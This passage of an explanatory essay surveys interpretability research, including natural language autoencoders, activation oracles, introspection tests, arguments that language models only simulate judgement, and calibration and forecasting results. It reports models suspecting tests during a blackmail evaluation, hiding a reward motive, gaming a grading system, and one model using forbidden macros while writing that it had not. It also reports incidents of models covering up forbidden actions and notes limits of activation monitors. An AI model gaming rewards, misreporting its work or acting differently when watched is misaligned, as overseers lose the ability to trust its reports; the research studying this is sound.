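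In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, a powerful non-linear mapping got perfect scores on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. It also worked on small trained models that had never learned the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only in a fully trained model that could do it. This suggests that the linear mappings were detecting something real, but the researchers say they can't turn that intuition into a formal argument. Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss information that a network stores in another form, but if they allow any mapping, they can find whatever they like.

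How serious this is depends on how often networks store information in non-linear forms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody has found a language model trained on ordinary text that uses a variable stored non-linearly, although some small networks trained to repeat sequences do. That supports the usual restriction, but researchers have mostly searched with linear tools. An observer can also easily mistake a linear representation for a non-linear one, as happened with the Othello board until someone tried different categories.

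### Why searching is slow

Even if a task had only one smallest circuit, an observer might never find it. Our network of four units has 16 possible circuits, but a network of 300 units has more possible circuits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A clever method can sometimes find an answer without checking every possibility, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that such a method is unlikely to exist for many questions about circuits.

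One of these questions is whether a network contains a circuit below a given size that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input. They showed that this is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is always fast, and most computer scientists believe none exists. If that belief is correct, no fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size either. The problem remains hard for networks with fewer layers. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still. Counting the circuits that work is also intractable, so an engineer who has found one may have no practical way to learn how many others there are.

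Easier questions can still be useful. Adolfi and colleagues give a fast method for finding a circuit that works and contains at least one unit it can't do without. Deleting units from our example one at a time shows why this is easier. If we delete unit 1, the other three still do the task. If we then delete unit 3, the remaining two fail. So units 2, 3 and 4 form a working circuit, and unit 3 is essential to it. But unit 2 contributes nothing, and we have missed the pair of units 1 and 2. Adolfi and colleagues think popular search methods may often find circuits of this kind, which would help explain why their results contain unnecessary parts and vary with the settings.

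These results describe the worst case for a simple type of network that also forms part of most language models. Real trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it.

### How to narrow the choice

Adding constraints, such as requiring mappings to be linear or features to be sparse, can reduce the number of readings, but the result is then only as good as the reason for the constraint. Some evidence supports the restriction to linear mappings. Much less evidence supports the choice of dictionary size, which Leask and colleagues call subjective. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly concluded that an observer can infer goals from behaviour only by adding assumptions.

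A better test is whether a reading correctly predicts cases that weren't used to produce it. Sutter and colleagues trained their powerful mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. It scored low, so it had learned something about those particular names rather than how the model handles givers in general. The Othello probes passed a harder test, since their directions still worked on boards that could not occur in a real game. Sutter and colleagues' proof shows only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Even so, their non-linear mappings did generalise to new sentences when the names were familiar, so an observer has to think carefully about which cases are new enough.

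Prediction can't distinguish between readings that agree about every case, such as the two descriptions of the restaurant network. One response is that these readings don't compete. A room can be both 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and a feature can represent Einstein by combining "scientist" with "Germany". The network of four units contains both circuits, and a full account would include both. Méloux and colleagues ask whether explanations have to be unique, and suggest that explanations that let us predict and control a system may be enough for some purposes. They also consider stricter standards for those who think understanding requires a single explanation, including checking each explanation against several independent criteria.

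This response works well when one reading can be translated into the other, but not for the engineer's readings of the "safety test" feature, because Claude can't both believe that it is in a test and have rejected the idea. Those readings should lead to different predictions. If Claude behaves well because it believes it is being tested, weakening that belief should make blackmail more likely. If it has already rejected the idea, weakening the feature should change little. If the engineer weakens the feature and nothing changes, she has some evidence against the worrying reading, provided that the model didn't also store the belief elsewhere.

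## Translating activations into sentences and asking the system itself

A feature labelled "safety test" gives the engineer a concept, but she needs a whole sentence to tell her whether Claude believes it is in a test. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, released in May 2026, turn activations into sentences. In one run of the blackmail test, Claude chose not to use blackmail and wrote nothing about being tested, but the tool's description of its activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The engineer could also ask Claude what it was thinking. With either method, she still has to work out whether the answer is true of the state it is supposed to describe.

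### How the translation works

The method uses three copies of a language model. The target is the model researchers want to understand, and training leaves it unchanged. The verbalizer turns one of the target's activations into a description, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Nobody can check a description directly against what the activation represents, so Anthropic counts the description as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

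Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the verbalizer and the reconstructor together by repeating four steps:

1. The target reads a passage, and the researchers save its activation at one token, from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. They insert this activation into the verbalizer's prompt, in a place where a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes four or five short pieces of text about it.
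3. The reconstructor reads that text and produces a list of numbers as long as the original activation.
4. The researchers measure how far apart the two lists are. They adjust the reconstructor to reduce the distance, and adjust the verbalizer to favour descriptions that lead to small distances.

If h is the activation, d is the description and R(d) is what the reconstructor produces from it, training tries to minimise

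error = average of ‖h − R(d)‖²

The term inside the average is the squared distance, which we get by subtracting one list from the other, squaring each difference and adding up the results. The reconstruction score compares this error with the error from guessing the average activation, m, every time:

score = 1 − error / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 3) and (3, 1), with an average of (2, 2). Guessing the average gives an error of 1² + 1² = 2 for each. If the reconstructor produces (1.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 1.5), its error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for each, and the score is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

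This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore train on examples first. They give Claude Opus 4.5 the beginning of a passage and ask it what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce this answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the answer. After this stage, the score is 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from this style. In early experiments without the examples, some runs produced garbled text even as the score rose. So the descriptions are readable partly because they began as imitations of one model's guesses about another, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this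 introduces unknown biases.

### Editing a description to change behaviour

One way to test a description is to edit it and see whether the edit changes what the target does. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activation at the end of this line already mentioned a rabbit, before Opus had written anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse and the carrots with cheese, rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference between the two to Opus's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, Opus stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", but the change worked cleanly only about half the time.

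Since the edited description contained "mouse", the push may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but a line in its instructions showed that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and added the resulting difference to the activation, Opus gave odd numbers much more often. The researchers take this as evidence that the description captured what Opus believed about its situation. The effect depends on small details of the prompt and doesn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

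Šekrst and Geld (2026) suggest a more modest interpretation in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, in which the added difference may work like an extra line in Opus's prompt stating that even numbers bring a penalty. The experiment would then show that the state affects Opus's choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

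The descriptions have also helped researchers find the causes of odd behaviour. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and references to that language appeared in the descriptions long before Opus used it. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. Because they could check the training data, they didn't have to trust the descriptions.

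### Detecting a suspicion of being tested

Researchers have no record of whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions changed when that belief should change. They collected transcripts from 16 evaluations and from ordinary use, and described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response. Another model judged every description, and the researchers counted a transcript as "aware" if at least one of its 50 descriptions showed awareness of a test.

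By this measure, Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The figure was 16% in an evaluation of whether it takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, where it never stated this suspicion. In ordinary conversations on Claude's website, it was under 1%.

These percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens. If each description independently had a 0.6% chance of showing awareness, the share of transcripts with at least one such description out of 50 would be 1 − 0.994⁵⁰, or about 26%. The SWE-bench result therefore doesn't mean that Opus was 26% confident, or that it spent a quarter of its time thinking about tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only for comparison. The gap between benchmarks and ordinary use is more informative than any single percentage.

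They also pushed Opus's activations towards a pattern associated with being tested, which raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried. Pushing the other way lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on every one, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

This is good evidence that the descriptions track something related to testing. Šekrst and Geld object that they could be tracking something other than a belief, such as a record that the prompt looks artificial or resembles a benchmark, since such a record would respond to the same changes. An engineer could try to separate these possibilities with prompts that look like exam questions but include good evidence that a real student needs help. If the descriptions still mentioned a test, they would probably be tracking the format.

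The tool can also miss a suspicion that Claude states openly. In the blackmail evaluation, Claude's suspicion that it was being tested appeared more often in its written responses than in the descriptions. This was partly because the 50 tokens covered little of a long response, but even descriptions of the activations right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. If the engineer finds no sign of suspicion in the descriptions, she shouldn't conclude that Claude believed the scenario was real.

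### Errors in the descriptions

The descriptions often contain false details. One description of the rabbit prompt quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly constant throughout training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were right about a text's theme more often than about its details, and that claims which recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also made the reconstruction worse, on average, than deleting a false one, but this pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

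These findings are all about claims that researchers could check against the text. The engineer is more interested in claims about what Claude was thinking, and nobody has measured how often those are true. It is reasonable to read those claims for repeated themes too, instead of relying on single sentences, but we don't know whether the findings apply to them.

### What a good reconstruction proves

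Šekrst and Geld point out that a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation without being true of it. Similarly, a taxi driver can find the building that everyone in a village calls "the haunted house" even if it has no ghosts. If the verbalizer produced "suspects a test" whenever the target processed exam-like formatting, the reconstructor could learn what the phrase stood for and rebuild the activation very well.

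The two models could also have developed a private code in which word order or odd phrasing carried information that a human reader wouldn't notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. But this doesn't rule out a systematic mistake, because a reconstructor that has learned to recover the activation from a consistently wrong description could still do so after the description is translated.

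A higher reconstruction score doesn't always mean a more useful description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Early in training, the descriptions got better at revealing when a book was written and at naming a plausible method for a maths problem. They then got worse at both while the reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may have dropped information useful to a human investigator to make room for information more useful to the reconstructor.

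They also tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that another model could confirm from the text. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing it throughout made them vague. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring each claim to be both true of the activation and grounded in it. This is closer to what the engineer needs, though a claim could meet the standard without showing how the target later uses the state.

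### Activation oracles

An engineer with a particular question about a model, such as whether it is aware that it is in an evaluation, might prefer an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. Researchers train oracles on cases where they know the answer. For example, they might take an activation from a conversation where a user told a model to discuss quantum mechanics, and ask the oracle how that model engages the user.

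An engineer can ask an oracle about a subject that a verbalizer might leave out, but the question itself gives the oracle a hint. If the engineer asks whether Claude thinks it is in a test, the oracle's answer can be a guess based on the question, whereas a verbalizer that mentions a test has had no such hint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10% either way. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers note that their training data was narrow, which probably made these problems worse.

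The need for known answers also limits what oracles can learn. Nobody has a set of activations labelled with what a model secretly believed, so an oracle trained on easier questions has to generalize to the ones that matter most.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* that both oracles and natural language autoencoders can give incomplete or invented descriptions. In their method, one model reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate model answers questions using only that text. The method beat the strongest existing one by up to 17.1 percentage points at recovering the gist of the source and by up to 9.3 at recovering the details. Researchers can also read the reconstructed text to see where an answer came from. However, the engineer already has the source text and wants to know how Claude interpreted it.

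### Whether descriptions reveal more than the text

A careful reader might say from the text alone that the blackmail scenario looked like a test. A verbalizer or an oracle could do the same if it recovered enough of the text from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines this possibility for earlier methods by giving the describing model the original text instead of the activations. On some tasks, the descriptions seemed to add nothing to what that model could learn from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise expect a model with the whole text to do well on their basic evaluations, which they use only to compare autoencoders.

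Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that the target model had but couldn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English. They phrased each question in 32 ways and gave Qwen either the text or descriptions of its own activations from four to eight places in the text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every phrasing, so the descriptions seem to reveal information that Qwen can't easily report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen when it read the text alone. An observer with a stronger model might therefore learn more by having it read the transcript, but she would learn what the text implies, not what Qwen had detected in it.

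Another of their tests is about why a model gave a wrong answer. Qwen read 30 multiple-choice questions with a square beside each correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen got that last question wrong, the researchers removed the square and asked again to see whether its answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from a description whether the square had influenced Qwen. Performance didn't improve after early training, or when the researchers gave the verbalizer activations from more layers and earlier tokens. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which several ways of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

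They suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. That would make sense if such dispositions are mostly in the weights, as in Chalmers's rough mapping. It would also seriously limit the blackmail test, because the engineer wants to know what Claude would have done if it had believed the scenario was real.

The best evidence that descriptions add something comes from an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it thought would earn a high score from the system that grades its answers. For example, it put chocolate in every recipe. It had learned what that system supposedly scores highly from documents about a fictional study. An automated investigator then had to discover the motive behind the model's odd habits without access to the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time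 with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

The verbalizer in this game began as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about the fictional study. Some of its descriptions may have come from what it had already learned instead of the activation it was given. Such descriptions would still help an investigator find the motive, but they would weaken the claim that she was reading the target's thoughts at that moment.

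### Why written reasoning can mislead

If descriptions are unreliable, the engineer might ask Claude directly whether it thought the scenario was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two problems with this. The question could lead Claude to connect clues it hadn't connected at the time, and Claude might not answer honestly. Reading the reasoning Claude wrote before acting avoids the first problem, but that reasoning can be incomplete (leaving out something that affected the answer) or unfaithful (giving the wrong account of how Claude reached it).

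Opus didn't mention the reward in its reasoning when it gave even numbers. In a more worrying case, researchers told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros, which are shortcuts for longer code. It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it was trying to mislead whoever graded its work, but none of that appeared in its writing.

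Opus 4.6 also sometimes worked through a maths problem, repeatedly reached the correct answer of 24, and then gave 48. The researchers suspected it had memorised a wrong answer during training. Whatever the cause, the written calculation hadn't determined the answer, so reading it as an explanation of the 48 would have been misleading.

A model does a lot of computation between one written word and the next, and training it to write good answers doesn't require the writing to match that computation. Written reasoning is still useful evidence, particularly on problems that a model can't solve without notes. But models are becoming less dependent on notes. Besides the change in Claude Mythos 5.2 mentioned earlier, Lindsey cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

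Šekrst and Geld think natural language autoencoders bring back the problem they were supposed to solve. Both a model's written reasoning and an autoencoder's descriptions are words that training produces to go with a process, and people then treat them as a report on it. Šekrst and Geld also compare this with findings in psychology that people's accounts of their own thinking can differ from the process that governs their behaviour. I think the comparison is fair, but the descriptions have one advantage, which is that training rewards the verbalizer for conveying what is in the activation. A model that writes out its reasoning may have no such incentive.

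### A causal test for introspection

A model could describe its own state correctly by guessing, so a true self-report is not necessarily introspective. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose that a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They don't require the model to be conscious or to have direct access to its own states.

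Their first example doesn't meet this standard. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. Gemini claimed to have pictured elephants on the savanna and to have read the poem aloud several times. It couldn't have read anything aloud, and it was most likely imitating how human writers describe their work. Parts of the account might loosely fit what happened inside the model, but there is no good reason to think those processes caused the account.

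The second example is about temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Gemini 1.0 Pro has no direct access to this setting. Comșa and Shanahan asked it to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. It answered correctly both times, saying "low" after writing that elephants are the largest land animals and "high" after writing about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents". The temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence affected the report, so these reports are introspective by Comșa and Shanahan's definition. The model isn't always right, and they present the examples to clarify the concept, not to measure the model's accuracy.

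Anyone else could have made the same judgement by reading the sentence, so an observer learns nothing new from this kind of report. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two stricter conditions for a test of introspection. The model must not be able to pass by using clues in its input, and passing must require it to represent its own representations instead of just using them. The temperature example fails the first condition, because the clue is in the text the model has just written.

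### Inserting a concept

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised an experiment that comes closer to meeting these conditions. A researcher finds the activation pattern that goes with a concept, such as bread, and adds it to the model's activations while the model processes unrelated text. She then asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. The text contains no clue, and she knows the right answer because she inserted the concept herself. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares the procedure to targeted neurosurgery.

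According to Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread'* (2026), Claude Opus detected a concept researchers had inserted about one time in five, and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, also found that some models could use their memory of earlier intentions to tell their own words from words researchers had put into their responses. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. Lindsey concludes that models have some awareness of their internal states, but calls it "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

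Claude raised no false alarms, so it wasn't simply agreeing that something was there. But a model might detect a disturbance without detecting that it was internal, and the inserted pattern might then make "bread" the natural word to say. Singh and colleagues found that models couldn't reliably tell tampering with their activations from changes to their input, which suggests that they notice anomalies in general rather than internal ones specifically.

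A model's denial may be no more reliable than its agreement. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model denied that anything had happened, but its activations contained clear signs of detection, which weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in such models, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The mutual information between the nine inserted concepts and the model's answers rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give about 3.17 bits, so the model did better than chance but was still far from reliable.

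Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated a year of such experiments on a wide range of models and calls the results "fairly messy". Other factors could explain much of what looked like introspection, including some models' tendency to deny having mental states. Shiller doesn't rule out that the strongest models can introspect, but outsiders can't inspect those models, so he thinks the companies that own them should show that they are different. For now, a report from Claude that it did or didn't suspect a test is evidence that the engineer still needs to check.

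### Anthropic's change of priorities

In the December 2026 update on his team's priorities, Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. He considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic also increasingly has to investigate incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

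Investigators can treat a description as a lead and check it against the training data or with new experiments, as the researchers did when Opus answered in Russian. There is much less time for checking when a monitor has to catch a dangerous action as it happens, and Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

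## The argument that language models only simulate judgement

An engineer who looks for Claude's belief about whether it is being tested assumes that Claude can have such a belief. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, and several colleagues argue that language models can't. In their view, a model produces the kind of text that people produce after judging something, without judging anything itself.

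People who make this argument mean more by judgement than giving the right answer. A person judges a claim by checking it against evidence and other things she knows. She may change her mind when she meets a counterexample, and she can decide that she doesn't know enough to have an opinion. A kitchen scale gives right answers without doing any of this. The argument is therefore about how a model arrives at its answers, and good answers alone can't refute it.

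### The experiment with news outlets

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2025) tested six models: Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. All are well behind current models. Each model read text from the homepages of 2,286 English-language news outlets, labelled each outlet reliable or unreliable, gave its political leaning and listed keywords to explain the rating. The prompt didn't define "reliable".

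The researchers compared these labels with the ratings of NewsGuard, a company whose assessors apply fixed rules on matters such as correcting errors and disclosing owners. The models identified between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered unreliable. They were less accurate about reliable outlets. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly labelled 35% of these unreliable, and GPT-4o mini 32%. A second rating service, Media Bias/Fact Check, covered 916 of the outlets. The models' agreement with it on outlets of high or low credibility was often more than 90%, but Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o mini labelled about three-quarters of the medium-credibility outlets unreliable.

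Loru and colleagues suspect that the models reached these ratings through associations between words. Keywords such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state" were linked to unreliable outlets, and "local news" to reliable ones. The models also wrongly rated reliable outlets as unreliable more often if the outlets leaned to the right. Loru and colleagues think the models may have learned that extremist language and misinformation tend to occur together, and then overgeneralised. They don't take the errors as a sign of partisan preferences.

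When the models were given only an outlet's web address, Gemini's score on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77. A model can't assess a page it hasn't been given, so much of the agreement with NewsGuard may have come from what the models had already learned about the outlets.

But a person who recognised a newspaper's address would also have an opinion of the newspaper before reading it, and relying on that opinion would often be sensible. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi himself lists expectations about a source among the things people use to judge a headline. The keywords are even weaker evidence, because they are explanations the models wrote of their own ratings, and such explanations may not match the computation that produced the ratings.

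In the second part of the experiment, people and a model followed the same procedure. Loru and colleagues recruited 50 adults with no training in assessing news. Each person picked five of six criteria and ranked them by importance. The criteria were factual accuracy, clear ownership, named authors, diverse perspectives, professional writing and manipulative language. They then each visited six Italian news sites, read up to two articles on each, rated the site on the chosen criteria and said whether it was reliable. A chain of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash went through the same steps for 27 of the 37 sites the people had rated. Some of the other sites had blocked automatic downloads.

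The agents caught every site that NewsGuard considered unreliable but rejected many that it considered reliable. They also rejected 77% of the sites that people trusted. The people did about as well as chance. Nearly all the people and agents ranked factual accuracy first. The agents usually put clear ownership among their top three criteria, while people rarely did and gave more weight to tone and style.

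This is good evidence that the people and the agents relied on different cues, but poor evidence that only the people were judging. Loru and colleagues suggest that people put accuracy first because they deliberate, and models because of associations learned in training, but the experiment observed only that both put accuracy first and didn't measure deliberation. On ownership, the agents were closer to professional fact-checkers than the people were. The sample is also small, as Loru and colleagues acknowledge, and the experiment used only one model.

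The account in Scientific American describes 50 people and six models rating news sources and justifying their ratings. It says that people referred to facts, past events and experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language. But in the original paper's description of the method, people gave numerical ratings and a yes-or-no answer, and the paper mentions no written justifications from them to compare with the models'.

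A more direct test would change only the outlet's name on a page, or only add a statement of who owns the outlet. If changing the name affected the rating and adding the statement didn't, we would have a better reason to think the model was relying on reputation alone.

### Similar answers from different processes

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make the general argument in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They describe a model writing text as a walk through a network of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next and picks one. The process favours likely continuations, but nothing in it distinguishes true ones from false ones. A conclusion is where the walk ends. On this view, a made-up fact isn't a malfunction, because the same process produces true and false sentences. A larger model estimates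 the probabilities better, but it still has no check on whether a sentence is true.

This describes the last step of the computation fairly well, but it leaves out how the model arrives at the probabilities. The Othello model also only assigns probabilities to the next move, yet it computes them partly from an internal record of the board. Cabitza and Colombo (2026) object in *Beyond Epistemia* that the probability of each token depends on the whole context and on representations built up over many layers, not on fixed links between words. Someone dictating a proof also chooses one word after another, which doesn't show whether she understands the proof.

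### Seven differences from human judgement

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also divide human judgement into seven stages and argue that models do something different at each. In the first stage, grounding, people start from what they see and hear, while a model starts from text. A model that reads "say that again and see what happens" in a transcript may miss a threat that anyone in the room would have heard. But a person who had only the transcript wouldn't hear the tone of voice either, although having heard angry people before would help her. People also learn most of what they know about distant places and past centuries by reading. A judge with less evidence will make more mistakes, but that doesn't mean she isn't judging.

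The next step is parsing. People see a scene as containing objects, other people and their intentions, whereas a model splits text into tokens and may do so badly, for example by splitting "therapist" into "the rapist". Cabitza and Colombo reply that these two steps don't correspond. They compare tokenization to moving a pen, which may be necessary for writing a legal argument but doesn't correspond to interpreting one. It might be fairer to compare tokenization to what happens in the eye before a person has recognised anything.

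The third difference is experience. People remember particular events, and from an early age they have some grasp of how objects move and what other people are thinking. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models have only statistical associations between words, so they may accept physically impossible stories or lose track of who believes what. A language model clearly has no childhood memories, but the claim that it has *only* associations between words is much stronger. The Othello model is tiny, but its internal representation of the board shows that training on sequences can produce more than a record of which items tend to occur together.

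People also care how things turn out, and their goals determine what counts as success. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that training on human ratings only teaches a model to behave as if it had preferences. They cite a finding that models objected to harassing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but accepted torturing one for the same purpose, which suggests that the answers did not reflect a stable value. One reply is that a system can have goals in Chalmers's broad sense without caring about anything. The version of Claude that put chocolate in every recipe, for example, did many different things for the sake of a high score. It is also unclear why judging a claim should require caring about it. As Cabitza and Colombo point out, people often hold a view for reasons unrelated to evidence and find arguments for it afterwards.

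Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that people reason about causes by asking what would have happened if things had been different, while models rely on correlations and do much worse with unfamiliar or hypothetical causes. They add that what models do "lacks any genuine reasoning". That claim has become harder to defend since 2025. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he no longer doubts that language models can produce new insights, because they can now solve important open problems in mathematics. First Proof Project's *Third Batch* (2026) tested AI systems on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved without making the solutions public, so the systems couldn't simply recall the answers. About 30 referees graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them.

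Finding a proof that no one has published looks like reasoning, unless "association" covers any computation at all. However, mathematics contains no causes, so this success is weak evidence about whether models understand causes. People also make mistakes about causes, often inferring them from correlation alone.

The difference in values is harder to dispute. A person who makes a judgement commits herself to it and may lose money, a friendship or her job if she is wrong, whereas a model loses nothing. But this seems to bear more on who should be accountable for a judgement than on whether anyone has weighed the evidence, since we ask human judges to withdraw from cases in which they have something at stake.

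That leaves metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. People can notice that they are unsure, look for more information and decline to give an opinion. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that models "lack metacognition entirely" and always have to produce an output. A model does always have to produce another token, but the tokens can spell out "I don't know". Quattrociocchi and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that such phrases are only more language and don't report any internal level of confidence. Researchers can test part of this claim by checking whether a model's stated confidence rises and falls with its accuracy.

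### Whether models can track uncertainty

Some critics argue that the supposed impossibilities in this area are all differences in calibration. Any reasoner with limited evidence has to use its confidence to decide whether to act, check further or hold back. People's confidence comes partly from living with the consequences of past decisions, while a model's comes from patterns in data. On this view, both do the same kind of thing, and the remaining question is how well each does it.

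A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. As *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) stresses, a calibrated model can still be wrong. A common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, we put answers into groups with similar stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were correct:

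ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

*LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) gives an example that supports the sceptics. A language model made predictions about patients from tables of clinical data and gave a confidence of 0.937 for every prediction. It was right 68.3% of the time. Because all its predictions fall into one confidence group, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.937 − 0.683 = 0.254. If the model had given 0.683 for every patient, its ECE would have been zero, but a doctor still couldn't have told which predictions to double-check. Judging one's own reliability well requires telling the safe answers from the doubtful ones as well as getting the average right.

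*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five leading models on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. All five were overconfident, with ECEs from 0.12 to 0.40, and reasoning for longer made their calibration worse. The paper also used the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Someone who says 0.7 will score on average

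0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

while someone who says she is certain it will happen will average 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. So overstating one's confidence makes the score worse. Only one of the five models did better than a forecaster who always gave the overall rate at which such events occur.

Models differ widely in whether they decline to answer when they should. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) gave models questions whose answers nobody could know, along with fabricated evidence. With the most evidence, two models committed to an answer every time, while a smaller model from one of the same developers never did. The ability to decline therefore doesn't simply grow with a model's general capability. Because a model with poor judgement could also avoid committing by refusing every question, the paper also measures whether models decline unanswerable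 questions more often than answerable ones. It concludes that the models do judge what they can know, but that this judgement often doesn't control whether they answer.

There is also reason for caution about expected calibration error (ECE), which can depend on how answers are grouped. On one set of answers, the error was 0.079 with five groups and 0.211 with ten, so the same models could look well or badly calibrated.

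### The near tie in forecasting

Forecasting tournaments are a harder test, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares AI systems with professional forecasters. Its questions in spring 2026 included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Its scoring formula differs from the Brier score but also rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe.

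*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The table shows the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would mean the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
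| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
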